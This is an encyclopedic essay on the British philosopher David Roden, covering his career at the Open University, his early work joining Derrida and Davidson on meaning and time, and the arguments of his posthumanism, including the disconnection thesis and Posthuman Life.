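# David Roden: a career in the philosophy of posthumanism

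## Education, teaching posts and the Open University

David Roden is a British philosopher who writes about posthumanism, a loose set of ideas about what might come after human beings or after the traditional picture of them. His best-known work is *Posthuman Life* (2014), which Routledge published while he was teaching at the Open University, Britain's main distance-teaching university. In it he defends speculative posthumanism, the thesis that descendants of current humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. He came to posthumanism fairly late. He trained in the work of the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, and his early papers were largely about language and meaning. He also writes a blog, Enemy Industry, and has more recently published experimental fiction.

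Two neighbouring positions are easy to confuse with his. Transhumanism is the ethical view that humans may and should improve their capacities by technology. Roden's thesis carries no such recommendation: someone could accept that posthumans are possible, think the possibility important, and want to prevent it. Critical posthumanism, a view common in the humanities, holds that technology and theory undermine the idea of the human as a self-sufficient, central subject. That is a claim about a concept, whereas Roden's claim concerns things that might one day exist. In the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. David Roden*, a profile from the years when he was writing the book, the possible "descendants" include synthetic life forms, artificial intelligences and uploaded minds. (The foundation, which concerns itself with catastrophic risks, has Roden on its philosophy advisory panel.)

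Much of this draws on the idea of the technological singularity, the point at which machines or enhanced minds that improve themselves pass beyond human understanding. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave it that name. In announcing an Open University seminar, *Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis* (2011), Roden called Vinge's idea philosophically important because it makes us consider a posthuman condition that succeeds the human one. He then asked whether this prospect presupposes a human essence.

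### Bristol, Cardiff and the first teaching posts

Roden read philosophy at the University of Bristol from 1979 to 1982 and took an upper second. The next higher education entry in his *Curriculum Vitae* is a part-time doctorate at Cardiff University, with study dated 1991 to 1998. Cardiff awarded the degree on 12 July 1999. Christopher Norris supervised his thesis, "The Metaphysics of the Deconstructive Text".

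Deconstruction is Derrida's way of showing that meanings and concepts depend on what they seem to exclude. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jacques Derrida* says that it targets the habit, in metaphysics since Plato, of setting up pairs such as presence and absence, or speech and writing, and ranking one term above the other. Derrida first reverses the ranking and then tries to unsettle the pair itself. For instance, he argues that speech already has the traits that supposedly make writing inferior, such as the ability to work when the author is absent.

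The choice of supervisor mattered because Derrida's readers in the English-speaking world were mostly in literature departments. Norris had written an introduction to Derrida which, according to LibraryCat's summary, argues that the texts belong more to philosophy than to literature and discusses why philosophers had not engaged with them. Much of that resistance followed the divide between analytic and continental philosophy. Analytic philosophy, the dominant style in British and American departments, grew out of work on logic and language around 1900 and values explicit argument about well-defined problems. Continental philosophy is a looser term for traditions that began mainly in Germany and France, including phenomenology (the study of experience as the subject lives it) and deconstruction. Judging by its title, Roden's thesis took Norris's side, since metaphysics is a philosophical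 topic. Roden has worked across that divide ever since, and his CV lists deconstruction, philosophy of mind and cognitive science among his specialisms.

He taught throughout his doctorate. From 1992 to 1999 he was a lecturer in philosophy at Filton College in Bristol, and in 1993 he took the first stage of a City and Guilds teaching certificate in adult and further education at South Bristol College. He was an associate lecturer at Cardiff in 1997–1998. From 1998 to 2001 he was a visiting lecturer at the University of the West of England, where he led a course called Shapes of Knowing and, the year after, a module called Ethics and its Limits. In 2004–2005 he held a fixed-term lectureship in aesthetics at the School of Fine Art of the University of Wales Institute, Cardiff (UWIC). By then he had been tutoring for the Open University for two years.

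He also wrote book reviews in these years, on phenomenology for *Textual Practice* in 1993 and on Derrida's *Archive Fever* for *Radical Philosophy* in 1998. His Cardiff connection led to *Jacques Derrida* (2002), a four-volume collection of other people's writing about Derrida that he and Norris edited for Sage's series on masters of modern social thought. A research committee at Cardiff contributed £5,000 to the project, the only grant listed on Roden's CV.

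The CV dates the collection to 2002 in the list of books and to 2003 in the entry for the grant. The bookseller Blackwell's lists *Jacques Derrida* (2002) as published on 31 October 2002, while the library of the Czech Academy of Sciences catalogues *Jacques Derrida. Vol. 1* (2003) under the later year. The collection may have been released late in 2002 with 2003 on the title page, but this is a guess. The 418 pages given in the CV are probably the length of a single volume, since the German bookseller Sack lists Roden and Norris's *Jacques Derrida* at 1,568 pages for the set.

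The table of contents in CiNii, a Japanese library catalogue, lists about seventy pieces, by writers including Emmanuel Levinas, Hans-Georg Gadamer, Judith Butler and Terry Eagleton. Much of the selection is typical of a reference work for social theorists, but the second volume is more unusual. It opens with a piece by the logician Graham Priest on Derrida and self-reference, and one part covers iterability, Derrida's term for the way any sign can recur in new contexts, where its meaning may change. Two of the four essays in that part compare Derrida with Donald Davidson, an American analytic philosopher of language. Elsewhere in the volume, Karen Green and Paul Cilliers relate Derrida to how the brain works. In the third volume, Elizabeth Wilson discusses Derrida and Freud alongside theories of cognition that model the mind as a network of simple units.

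These essays bear on naturalism, the view that mind and meaning belong to the natural world and are open to scientific study. Few people in 2002 would have called Derrida a naturalist, but Roden soon argued in print for a naturalised deconstruction, and Davidson became the analytic philosopher he engaged with most. Roden's interests may have shaped the second volume, but Norris shared several of them, and the CV doesn't show which editor made which choices.

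### What "at the Open University" meant

Roden held several positions at the Open University, some of them at the same time, though short biographies usually say only that he is "at the Open University".

| Position | Dates in Roden's CV |
|---|---|
| Associate Lecturer in Philosophy | 2002–2022 |
| Research Associate in Philosophy | from 2004 |
| External PhD supervisor, Department of Music | 2007–2008, and from 2013 |
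| Lecturer in Philosophy (fixed term) | 2011–2012 and 2014–2015 |
| Research Affiliate in Philosophy | from 2012; end date uncertain |

Roden's twenty-year post was the associate lectureship, which differs from a lectureship at most conventional universities, where the person who teaches a course also designed it. According to the Open University's *Our Teaching Model*, a team of typically three to five academics spends two or three years writing a module, which then runs for about eight years. Associate lecturers work from home, generally part-time, and each teaches the module to a group of around twenty students. They run tutorials, mark assignments with detailed written comments, and are students' first contact for academic help. They may comment on drafts of the module but do not usually write it.

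That account comes from one of the university's science schools, but the Open University's general *Job Description* (2022) for associate lecturers describes the role in much the same way. Tutors use and build on the materials the module teams produce, and they must be available to students at agreed times in the evenings and at weekends. Tutors on postgraduate courses need a master's-level qualification.

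For most of Roden's time at the Open University, associate lecturers worked on poor terms. According to their union, UCU, in *New permanent contracts for Associate Lecturers at the OU* (2022), more than 4,800 of them did most of the university's teaching. The university hired them module by module, guaranteed them no minimum hours and gave them no paid time for scholarship. UCU was celebrating a contract it had just won, so it had reason to exaggerate the faults of the old one, but the terms it lists are specific and the new agreement replaced each of them. The permanent contract, which included some paid days for scholarship, took effect in August 2022. Roden's post ended that year. He gives no reason, and there is no evidence that the two events are connected.

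For most of the period when he published the work that made his name, Roden's tutoring contract paid him to teach other people's modules, not to do research. His research titles gave him a standing in the department, but it is unclear whether any money came with them. He also held two fixed-term lectureships, with a gap of about two years between them. These differed from the tutoring contract because an Open University lecturer helps to write modules and has research time as part of the job. In one school's published account, the ratio is roughly three parts teaching to two parts research.

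This also explains why the biographies seem to disagree. Routledge calls him Lecturer in Philosophy at the Open University, as does *How Human Will Posthumans Be?*, the Kurzweil Library's announcement of a 2014 talk. The Lifeboat Foundation calls him "Research Affiliate and Associate Lecturer". Each description was correct when it was published. *Posthuman Life* came out in October 2014, during the second lectureship, and Routledge's page still gives the title he held then. The New Centre gives the most complete description, saying that he has worked as both lecturer and associate lecturer.

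### Modules, the MA and music

Roden did more work on producing modules than most associate lecturers. From 2005 to 2014 he was on the team for Thought and Experience, a module in the philosophy of mind, and he chaired it in 2014. The Open University's *Metadata describing this Open University module* classes the module as level 3, the most advanced undergraduate stage, and dates it 2005–2013. His year as chair falls just outside those dates, but the university warns that such archive entries may be out of date, and a module team may still have work to do after the last full year of teaching. Roden joined in the year the module opened, so he probably worked more on running and revising it than on its original design.

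The university released the recordings that accompanied the course as *Thought and experience*, and they give an idea of the syllabus. In them, philosophers discuss theories from Aristotle, Galileo, Descartes and Hume, then offer their own views on consciousness, emotion, imagination, and the relation of thought to language. Much of this is close to Roden's writing on mind and meaning. For nearly ten years he taught mainstream philosophy of mind while he gradually turned to posthumans in his papers.

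Roden tutored students writing their dissertations on the philosophy MA from 2004 and sat on the module team in 2008–2009. From 2008 he was also national moderator of the programme's online conference, a forum where students around the country could argue with one another. Between 2004 and 2006 he gave day sessions for fellow tutors on problems with the university's computer systems.

The Open University's music department used Roden as an external supervisor of doctoral students in 2007–2008 and again from 2013. The role fits his other work. He has published on the metaphysics of sound and, according to his CV, has written a probabilistic sequencer and drum machine for Max/MSP, a software environment in which musicians build their own instruments. He has also listed himself as registered for an Open University degree in computing and mathematical sciences.

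### After 2022

Roden's CV is inconsistent about when his research affiliation ended. It lists the affiliation as running from 2012 to the present under academic appointments, but from 2012 to 2022 under research posts. The earlier end date is more likely. Roden has updated the CV since 2022, because it includes a book from 2023, but parts of it are out of date. It still lists Windows Vista among his software skills and describes him as tutoring MA dissertations "to date" as an associate lecturer, a post which the first page lists as ending in 2022. "Present" is probably also left over from an earlier version, and the music supervision, which he lists as continuing, may also have ended. No academic appointment on the CV begins after 2014.

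Roden appears to be an outside collaborator rather than an employee of Babeș-Bolyai University in Cluj-Napoca, Romania, which hosts his CV. The university's Posthuman Studies Research Group (PSRG) page lists him among ten associate members and external collaborators, separate from the four members who belong to the philosophy department. Others in his category include the prominent transhumanists Natasha Vita-More and James Hughes. The page lists posts elsewhere for most of them but describes Roden as an "Independent researcher", which is further reason to think that his Open University affiliation has lapsed.

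The group is one of five in the university's Center for Applied Philosophy, as the centre's *Presentation* shows. Roden's CV is on the centre's part of the website, evidently because he collaborates with the group. Aura-Elena Schussler, the lecturer who runs the group, dates its founding to December 2023 in Schussler's CV, so Roden's connection with it began after his teaching at the Open University ended.

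He has since been modestly active in the group. He sat on the scientific committees for Babeș-Bolyai University's *1st Posthuman Studies Conference* (2025), on varieties of transhumanism, and its *2nd Posthuman Studies Conference*, on the ethics of emerging technologies, held in Cluj on 12 and 13 June 2026. He gave no paper at either. Both programmes list a university for every other committee member, but only membership of the group for Roden.

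## Early work on Davidson, Derrida and meaning

In his first substantial papers after his doctorate, Roden brought together Derrida and Donald Davidson. Both philosophers deny that a meaning is an object a speaker attaches to a sound, and explain what a sign means by its relations to other signs and to the occasions of its use. Roden began with their disagreement over what it is for the same sign to occur twice.

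### Quoting a stranger

Davidson approached meaning through radical interpretation: how could someone work out what a speaker means and believes, starting from no knowledge of either? Suppose a visitor who knows no German notices that people say "Es regnet" when rain is falling and reject it under a clear sky. The visitor might propose:

> "Es regnet", said by a German speaker at some time, is true if and only if it is raining near the speaker at that time.

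The left side names a sentence of the speaker's language, and the right side gives, in the visitor's own language, the condition under which that sentence is true. A full theory would yield a statement like this for every German sentence. *A Davidsonian version of Dissemination and Abandonment*, another attempt to join the two philosophers, points out that speakers have an unlimited repertoire of sentences. The theory therefore can't be a list. It has to deal with words and constructions one by one and derive the truth conditions of whole sentences from them. Davidson took this design from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had worked it out for artificial languages.

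The visitor also knows neither what the speakers mean nor what they believe, and both affect which sentences they accept. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the visitor begins by assuming that speakers are mostly right about what is in front of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* applies this exercise equally to travellers and to people in line at the supermarket.

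Roden is interested in the quotation marks. The visitor has heard many separate noises, some shouted and some mumbled, and the theory treats them all as one sentence, which raises the question of what the quoted phrase names. In *Quotation*, Bennett (1988) describes Davidson's general account of quotation before proposing changes to it. On Davidson's account, quotation marks work rather like a pointing finger. They display one token, an individual inscription, and refer to the type it belongs to. This works on a page of English because readers already know which marks count as the same word, but the visitor doesn't yet know this about German.

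In *Radical Quotation and Real Repetition*, published in the journal Ratio in 2004, Roden defends what the abstract on PhilArchive calls a constructivist account of the things that make up the speaker's language. On the natural reading, the interpreter constructs the speaker's sentences while interpreting, rather than finding them ready-made, and refers to them by quoting what people said. Roden calls this "radical quotation" and claims that it requires repeatable events.

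As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Davidson needed events to make logical sense of adverbs (if someone spoke slowly, there was a speaking, and it was slow), and he took them to be unrepeatable particulars with a place and a time. He would therefore count Monday's utterance of "Es regnet" and Tuesday's as two events, whereas Roden thinks something has recurred and finds a close parallel in Derrida's iterability.

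Derrida developed that idea partly against J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher who studied how people do things, such as promising, by speaking. An actor who says "I promise" on stage promises nothing, and Austin set such cases aside as deviant. Derrida replied that people can use words to promise only if the same words can also be repeated without making a promise. In *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, Roden (2010) restates Derrida's stronger conclusion that repetition can't be the reappearance of one unchanging abstract object, since anyone can move a sign into another context where it means something different.

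Taken alone, this argument is weak. "Bank" has several meanings but keeps the same four letters, so a type can stay fixed while its meaning shifts. The argument is stronger in a Davidsonian setting, because if interpreters cannot settle which noises count as the same sentence until they have some idea what speakers mean by them, they have no fixed string of letters or sounds to rely on. But a follower of Davidson could keep unrepeatable utterances and say that interpreters group them by resemblance. Such grouping would serve much of the purpose Roden gives to repeatable events, and it seems to fit the constructivist side of his view about as well as they do.

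### Time and Husserl's case against naturalism

Roden (2005), in *Naturalising deconstruction*, used Derrida against the argument that science cannot explain the mind because science depends on the mind for its meaning. (The journal, Continental Philosophy Review, dates the paper to 2005, but Roden's CV lists it under 2006.) The argument comes from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, who held that a claim about any physical thing, including a brain, gets its meaning from the experiences in which such things could appear to someone. If so, brain science could not correct a description of experience. Philosophers call this a transcendental argument. It concerns the conditions that must hold for any experience or knowledge to be possible, and no experiment could overturn it.

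Roden argues that Derrida's account of time undermines Husserl's position, and then that a naturalist can use the same account within cognitive science.

Roden's *The Subject* (2004), a chapter in an introductory book on Derrida, details the quarrel about time. To hear a melody rather than just one note after another, a listener must somehow still have the earlier notes in mind. Husserl therefore held that every "now" has three inseparable aspects: an impression of the present note, a "retention" of what has just gone, and an anticipation of what is coming. In retention, the listener is supposed to be directly aware of the past as past, without having to recall it.

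Derrida saw a conflict between two of Husserl's demands. Husserl needs the flow of time to be continuous, in which case retention shades into ordinary recollection and no instant can be singled out for inspection. But he also makes the living present the source of all certainty, so he needs a sharp line between retention and memory. If the flow is continuous, reflection can't reach the structure that makes experience possible. Derrida's replacement is the "trace", the idea that each moment of consciousness is what it is through its relation to other, absent moments. His invented word *différance*, which combines the French for differing and deferring, covers this dependence and the way it always leaves the content of a moment open to later revision.

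The idea of a trace is not restricted to consciousness, and Roden's second step relies on this. His example is Derrida's reading of Freud's *Project for a Scientific Psychology*, an early attempt to explain the mind in terms of nerve cells. Freud asked how a nervous system could stay open to new stimulation and still keep a record of the old. He proposed that excitation lowers the resistance of the paths it travels, which Roden compares to the "Hebb rule" in the theory of neural networks. Derrida commented that memory must then consist in *differences* of resistance, because if all paths resisted equally, nothing would favour one over another. There is also no stored original to consult, and recalling a memory sends excitation down the path again, which changes the resistances. Roden compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that what a neural state signifies remains open until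 the rest of the system has used it.

The Freud example shows that one can state Derrida's idea in terms of a physical mechanism without obvious loss, but not that a cognitive scientist would gain a better model from it. Roden grants that Freud's neurology is irrelevant.

Much of the chapter concerns the self. On Roden's account, Derrida's subject is an effect of a shifting network of signs, with no principled boundary between its inside and outside. Media and institutions help to make up experience. For example, Kafka's parable "Before the Law" matches a passage in *The Trial* word for word, but it is a separate work with its own legal protection, and readers experience it as one because of conventions surrounding the text. Changing how texts are copied and stored may also change what it is like to read them. Roden thinks this view of the self helps naturalism, because a self that depends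 so heavily on the world is unlikely to be the origin of the world's meaning. He also notes Derrida's suggestion that the idea of the subject may return in a form that need not be human or even alive.

### A secular Derrida

Derrida wrote a good deal that sounds nothing like cognitive science, especially in his later work on ethics and law. Roden deals with this by separating two readings of Derrida, set out in *Naturalising deconstruction* and restated in the 2010 article. On the mystical reading, every sign bears the trace of something radically other that no theory could ever describe. On the secular reading, Derrida claims only that any theory that makes meaning depend on a finite context or system will leave something out, because the context can always change.

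Mystical and secular readers, for example, draw different conclusions from Derrida's claim that no legal rule fully determines how it is applied, and that each judgement is therefore partly a reinterpretation. The mystical reader finds in this an obligation to an Other beyond all calculation, while the secular reader concludes that legal language belongs to a complex system, sensitive to variations that no formal theory can capture. Most cases resemble earlier ones, so interpretation stays fairly stable, and judges have to be inventive only when something new turns up.

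Roden prefers the secular version because he argues that something can be *absolutely* beyond us only if some framework, such as Husserl's transcendental subject, fixes where "we" stop, and Derrida's own arguments undermined that framework. Roden concludes in *The Subject* that it is unclear whether those arguments can justify talk of "radical transcendence". He also points out that Derrida once criticised Emmanuel Levinas, from whom Derrida borrowed much of this language, for placing the other beyond our capacity to know.

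Roden acknowledges that most commentators read Derrida differently, as part of a transcendental tradition that criticises naturalism. One of them, Rodolphe Gasché, called trace and différance "quasi-transcendentals". They resemble Kant's conditions of possible knowledge, but reflection can't grasp them, so they can't serve as foundations. Someone who reads Derrida this way could fairly ask whether a naturalist like Roden can rely on the claim that every possible sign must be repeatable out of context. The claim covers all signs and nobody established it by experiment, so relying on it seems to be the kind of argument naturalists distrust.

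Roden can adequately defend using Derrida against Husserl. The objection about time derives a conflict from Husserl's own premises, so it needs no transcendental premises of its own. Roden came close to saying this in a later blog post, *Evan Thompson on Dark Phenomena* (2014), where he wrote that deconstruction supplies no wider transcendental warrant and only reveals an indeterminacy in the phenomenologist's. His positive use of Derrida is harder to defend. If iterability is a general theory of meaning, a naturalist has to treat it as open to revision and possibly false of some signs, which is not how Derrida presented it.

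The secular reading is also selective as an interpretation of Derrida, and works better as a proposal about which of his arguments to keep. Roden admits that Derrida consistently allied himself with thinkers like Levinas and Martin Heidegger, who sought conditions of thought that no science could describe. He also admits that Derrida's attachment to inherited philosophical concepts is foreign to contemporary naturalism.

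### Sounds and shades

Roden extended his interest in events to the philosophy of sound in "Sonic Art and the Nature of Sonic Events" (2010). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four views of where sounds are: at the hearer, at the vibrating object, in the medium between them, or nowhere in space. Philosophers also disagree about whether sounds are events or properties. Roden later cited his article on timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin playing the same note. Unlike pitches, which run from low to high, timbres vary along several dimensions at once and have no simple order. This difference later mattered to a larger argument.

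He made that argument at a Royal Institute of Philosophy conference in Bristol in September 2011 (Carel and Meacham, *Human Experience and Nature*, 2013) and published it as *Nature's Dark Domain* (2013). Phenomenologists assume that a person can check a description of an experience by reflecting on the experience. Roden replies that some features of experience are "dark", meaning that having the experience gives a person no understanding, even implicit, of what those features are. Dark features can still affect what someone feels or does, so scientists can study them from outside.

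Colour gives the clearest case. A viewer who sees two very similar red samples side by side can tell that they differ. But if one of them, Red-31, is later shown alone, the viewer can't say which of the two it is. By the figure Roden cites, people can tell apart around ten million colours in direct comparison, while there are about thirty colour words. The philosopher Diana Raffman attributes the gap to memory, which stores colours in coarser categories than those we see. To judge whether a description fits Red-31, a viewer has to be able to recognise it on seeing it again. Nobody can do this, so people can't test the description by reflection. Experimenters can still identify the viewer's state by the light that causes it and by its effects on behaviour.

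Alva Noë offers phenomenologists a possible reply. He argues that seeing a shade includes a tacit grasp of how it would vary, so a viewer can refer to unfamiliar shades by formula, as in "all blues lighter than this one". Roden objects that this assumes the finest shades are related in the same way as the ones we can recognise, which reflection can't establish. There is also no such formula for timbre. Roden compares eight seconds of *Concret PH*, a piece by Iannis Xenakis made of tiny grains of sound, with a loop that repeats its first second eight times. Roden suspects most listeners would hear that the loop lacks something but couldn't say what. He didn't test this prediction, but it is plausible.

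Dennett would deny that there is anything dark here, because he thinks a state the subject has no knowledge of isn't conscious. In an experiment by George Sperling, people saw twelve letters and numbers for a twentieth of a second. They reported seeing all or nearly all of them but could name only about four. Ned Block concludes that people experience more than they can report. Roden takes a position between Block's and Dennett's. The subjects knew they had seen an array, so they had some access to it, though poor, and the experience itself may have been vaguer than they supposed. Roden can therefore accept dark experience without assuming a sharp inner image that nobody can describe. But his position depends on consciousness coming in degrees, which a defender of Dennett need not accept.

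Time matters more to Roden than colour, because for Husserl time underlies the experience of any object. Roden develops Derrida's criticism into a dilemma. Either the flow of experience has gaps, which are dark, or it has none, and the threefold structure of the "now" must recur at every scale, however small, so that no finite person could ever inspect all of it. A phenomenologist might answer that we can grasp a rule without going through its instances. Roden considers a version of this answer and asks how anyone knows the rule holds at *every* scale. His objection seems right. A phenomenologist could still make the weaker claim that we never notice a gap, but Roden doubts that so thin an account of time could support Husserl's conclusions about objects.

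The philosopher Evan Thompson, reviewing the conference volume, found Roden's discussion of dark phenomena illuminating but rejected its conclusion. He argued that phenomenology provides new concepts for understanding nature as well as data about what people can introspect. Roden replied that he had never denied this. He denied only that unaided reflection could discover truths about experience that later science could not overturn.

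That answers Thompson, but another contributor, Michael Wheeler, had already accepted that such claims are open to revision. Wheeler still distinguished what it is to be an agent, which phenomenology can clarify, from the mechanisms that make agency possible, which cognitive science studies. He expected culture to change the details of how people make sense of things, but he thought every agent would still understand the world through some inherited background of meaning. Roden thought this too cautious, because if we don't know what lived time is, we can't know that every serious agent must have such a background. He went on to make the same point about posthumans.

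## From the singularity to Posthuman Life, 2008 to 2014

Roden wrote about cyborgs, which combine organism and machine, some years before he wrote about posthumans. His essay "Cyborgian Subjects and the Auto-Destruction of Metaphor" appeared in 2002 in *Crash Cultures*, a book about crashes of every kind.

He turned to posthumans in a chapter for Jason Eberl's *Battlestar Galactica and Philosophy* (2008). In the television series, humans built the Cylons as servants, and the Cylons rebelled. By the time of the story, some Cylons look human and wake up in identical bodies when they die. Roden asks whether humans and Cylons could ever share a just society.

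Roden borrows a test from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that fair rules are those people would choose if they didn't know what position in society they would hold. The choosers still need to know which goods everyone will want, and which of those goods institutions can share out. Roden finds that Cylons and humans would need different lists. Cylon technology controls health so thoroughly that a Cylon who falls ill has almost certainly suffered an injustice, whereas nobody wronged the human president when she developed cancer. Cylons also have no courts or police, so they can't have legally enforceable rights, which the humans would be very unlikely to give up. Separate rules for each group would amount to two societies. Roden ends by hoping that loyalties and love affairs between individuals might change both sides enough to make justice possible.

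In this chapter Roden defined posthumans as a new *species*. He soon abandoned that definition, but he still suspected that human moral concepts might not fit our successors.

### The posthuman impasse

In "Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism" (2010), Roden addressed transhumanists, who judge technologies by whether they give people freer and better lives. Vinge had suggested that a superintelligent machine might have no awareness of itself as a lasting subject. Ideas such as autonomy and responsibility would not apply to such a being, so transhumanists couldn't assess it by their own principles. But they would still have a duty to assess it, because the technologies they recommend might create it. Roden calls this problem the posthuman impasse.

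The example is worrying only if a mind without a subject makes sense. Roden finds support for the idea in Immanuel Kant, even though Kant thought human experience needs a subject to bind sensations into a single world. Kant also allowed that there could be another kind of mind, which knew things directly and had no sensations to bind. Most of his successors dropped this possibility, holding that a thing is only an object for some possible subject. Roden follows the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux in calling that view absurd, because it leaves no way to describe how subjects came into existence. The argument removes one objection to subjectless intelligence but does not show that such a thing could be built, and Roden does not claim that it does.

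Critical posthumanists had a quicker way to avoid the problem. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles holds that technology has shaped humans for as long as they have existed. The philosopher Andy Clark thinks that tools are often parts of our minds. When someone does a long sum on paper, Clark counts the marks on the page as part of the thinking. If we have always been cyborgs, brain implants and smart devices only continue what we already do, and Clark concludes that we should stop believing in a posthuman future.

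Roden accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion. If human minds come from changeable systems of bodies, tools and languages, a large enough change in those systems could produce minds of another kind. He agrees with the critical posthumanists that nobody can say in advance where the limits of human thought lie, and it follows that nobody can say in advance how posthumans would differ from humans. He also thinks they exaggerate how far they have undermined the older picture of the human. A person whose thinking involves a notebook as well as a brain can still weigh reasons and make choices, and being a citizen in a liberal society requires little more than that.

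His example of a large enough change is the loss of propositional attitudes, which are mental states whose content a sentence can state, such as the belief that Lima is the capital of Peru. Davidson argued that nobody can have beliefs without understanding that beliefs may be mistaken, which requires comparing one's own beliefs with other people's in a public language. Languages consist of separate symbols, so even a badly written "a" either is an "a" or isn't. The computer scientist Brian MacLennan described continuous systems, in which every tiny variation can carry meaning. One image in such a system can serve as a program for transforming any other image, which gives the system something like a grammar. Roden imagines people sharing thoughts of this sort in an immersive virtual reality. If language withered as a result, beliefs and desires might disappear too. The philosophers Paul and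 Patricia Churchland had suggested that our everyday theory of beliefs is false, whereas Roden suggests that people do have beliefs and that technology might abolish them.

Roden says that the science behind this case could turn out wrong, and many philosophers reject Davidson's premise because it seems to deny beliefs to dogs and babies. The case also has a problem on Davidson's own terms. The users of the new medium are supposed to be able to reflect and monitor themselves, so an interpreter who watched them notice and correct their mistakes would have good reason to credit them with beliefs, whatever format they thought in. The interpreter's translations might be hopelessly crude, but that would not show that the users had no beliefs.

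Roden adds that whether such people would count as posthuman depends on how far everyone else could still deal with them. He later based a definition on much the same idea.

### Leaving the Wide Human

*The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden 2013, though his CV dates the chapter to 2012) again starts from Vinge. If people invented a way of making minds more intelligent than their own, those minds could use it to make even more intelligent minds, and so on with no obvious stopping point. This works only if the technology is "extendible", meaning that improvements to it yield corresponding improvements in the minds it produces. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that sex, our only current method of making human-level minds, isn't extendible, because better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies.

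Roden's position doesn't depend on runaway intelligence, which is only one way technology might produce posthumans. He defends a weaker claim, speculative posthumanism, on the grounds that evolution has produced new forms of life before, including humans, and he sees nothing special about our own period that would prevent comparable novelty in the future.

Roden chose the word "alteration" over "enhancement" when he defined speculative posthumanism. The transhumanist Nick Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity, such as cognition or healthy lifespan, far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. Roden thinks this definition leaves out too much. The Borg in *Star Trek* are formidable as a collective, but each member has lost the power to reflect and act for itself. People who gave up language for MacLennan's images would likewise have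 gained one capacity and lost another, and there may be no common scale for judging whether they had improved.

The word "descendants" in the same definition must cover more than biological offspring, because an uploaded mind or an artificial intelligence has no biological parents. Roden therefore first widens the idea of the human. Biology and culture have long shaped each other. Dairy farming, for instance, favoured genes that let adults digest milk. People now rely on numerals, legal codes and cities, which rely on people in turn. Roden calls the whole system the Wide Human, and calls a member of the species *Homo sapiens* a narrow human. Anything belongs to the Wide Human if it depends on the system to keep functioning and contributes to it. Toothbrushes, mobile phones and domesticated animals all qualify. A wide descendant is anything that some part of the Wide Human, or an earlier wide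 descendant, brings about through a technical process.

Roden's disconnection thesis is that a wide descendant is posthuman if technical alteration has taken it out of the Wide Human, or if it descends from something that left in that way. Something leaves the Wide Human when it becomes able to function and replicate without the human network. Roden noted that the artificial intelligences of the time didn't qualify, because they depended on people to build and maintain them and on human equipment for power. He thought beings with deliberately reduced abilities were unlikely to achieve this independence, but he didn't rule it out.

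The definition leaves open what posthumans would be like. A more familiar approach would look for a human essence, a property no human can lack, and count as posthuman any descendant that had lost it. That would also make posthumans easier to evaluate. If the capacity for moral choice were essential to humans, we could already say that posthumans without it had lost something of great value. Roden objects that our best scientific explanations don't rely on essences. Many philosophers of biology regard a species as one large, scattered individual, a population whose members interbreed, and he thinks of the Wide Human in the same way, except that some of its parts are tools and institutions. The bioethicist Nicholas Agar had used this view of species to propose that posthumans would be a population that no longer interbred with ordinary humans. Roden had said something similar about the Cylons,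 but he now rejects Agar's proposal. Breeding barriers matter less once engineers can move genes between species, and they don't apply to machines.

Rick Searle, reviewing Roden's later book in *The King of Weird Futures*, asks why separation should make anything strange. Animals isolated on islands diverge from their relatives, but technology now develops everywhere at once. Searle therefore expects the most disruptive changes to come from inside the Wide Human, which has the power to turn a novelty into a transformation. Roden can fairly answer that he never offered disconnection as a measure of strangeness. But this separates his definition, which depends on independence, from his ethical problem, an impasse that comes from strangeness. A colony of simple mining robots that could repair and copy themselves beyond Neptune would be posthuman by his test, though quite easy to understand.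 People who merged their minds but kept their jobs and paid their taxes would not be posthuman, however baffling they became.

### Could anyone understand them?

In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, a July 2011 abstract for the chapter, Roden had originally used the name for the possibility that posthuman lives might lie beyond human understanding or values. He then considered an objection from Davidson, who argued that if a creature's signals defeated every attempt at radical interpretation, we would have no reason to regard them as a language. Davidson concluded that the idea of a wholly alien way of thinking makes no sense.

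Roden replied that this shows at most that posthumans would be interpretable in principle, not that *we* could interpret them. The reply seems right, but it made unintelligibility an awkward basis for a definition, since whether posthumans were intelligible would depend on who was trying to understand them and with what equipment. Later in the same abstract, Roden already described disconnection as wide descendants "splitting off" from the Wide Human. In the finished chapter, "disconnection" means only this splitting off, and a failure of understanding is one possible cause of it.

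In the same chapter, Roden also argues against the "radical alien", his term for a being no human could ever understand. Such a being could exist only if human thought had a fixed limit, and if humans have no essence, they have no fixed limit. Some people might learn to think both in sentences and in the new format, and so act as go-betweens. He mentions Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which "applied theologians" study godlike posthumans from observatories on the margins of the Milky Way.

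This relies heavily on the words "in principle". If understanding a posthuman means becoming rather like one, people who don't change will remain as puzzled as before. Humans can also have limits without having an essence. No human can outrun a cheetah, and we don't need a theory of human nature to believe that. Roden admits that posthuman thought might in fact be incomprehensible to everyone whom technology hadn't altered to a similar degree, and that possibility is the one that matters to anyone facing the impasse.

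### The argument of *Posthuman Life*

*Posthuman Life* (2014) retains the disconnection thesis as the fifth of its eight chapters, within a much longer argument. According to Routledge, Roden challenges the assumption, shared by supporters and opponents of human enhancement, that our successors would be better or worse versions of ourselves. John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), particularly valued the book's clarification of terms. For example, Roden classes transhumanism as a form of humanism, because transhumanists want to enhance the faculties, such as reason and autonomy, that humanists have always prized.

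Roden first argues that there is no known limit on how strange posthumans could be. Philosophers since Kant have proposed such limits, some saying that any agent must share a common world with us, and others that any experience must have a structure like that of human time. Roden answers the second group by arguing, as he did in "Nature's Dark Domain", that if parts of our own experience are hidden from us, reflecting on it can't reveal what all experience must be like. Kasper Raus, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, compares the result to Thomas Nagel's point about bats, whose experience is real but inaccessible to us. The analogy helps up to a point, but bats exist, whereas Roden has shown only that certain arguments against very strange minds fail, which doesn't tell us how likely such minds are.

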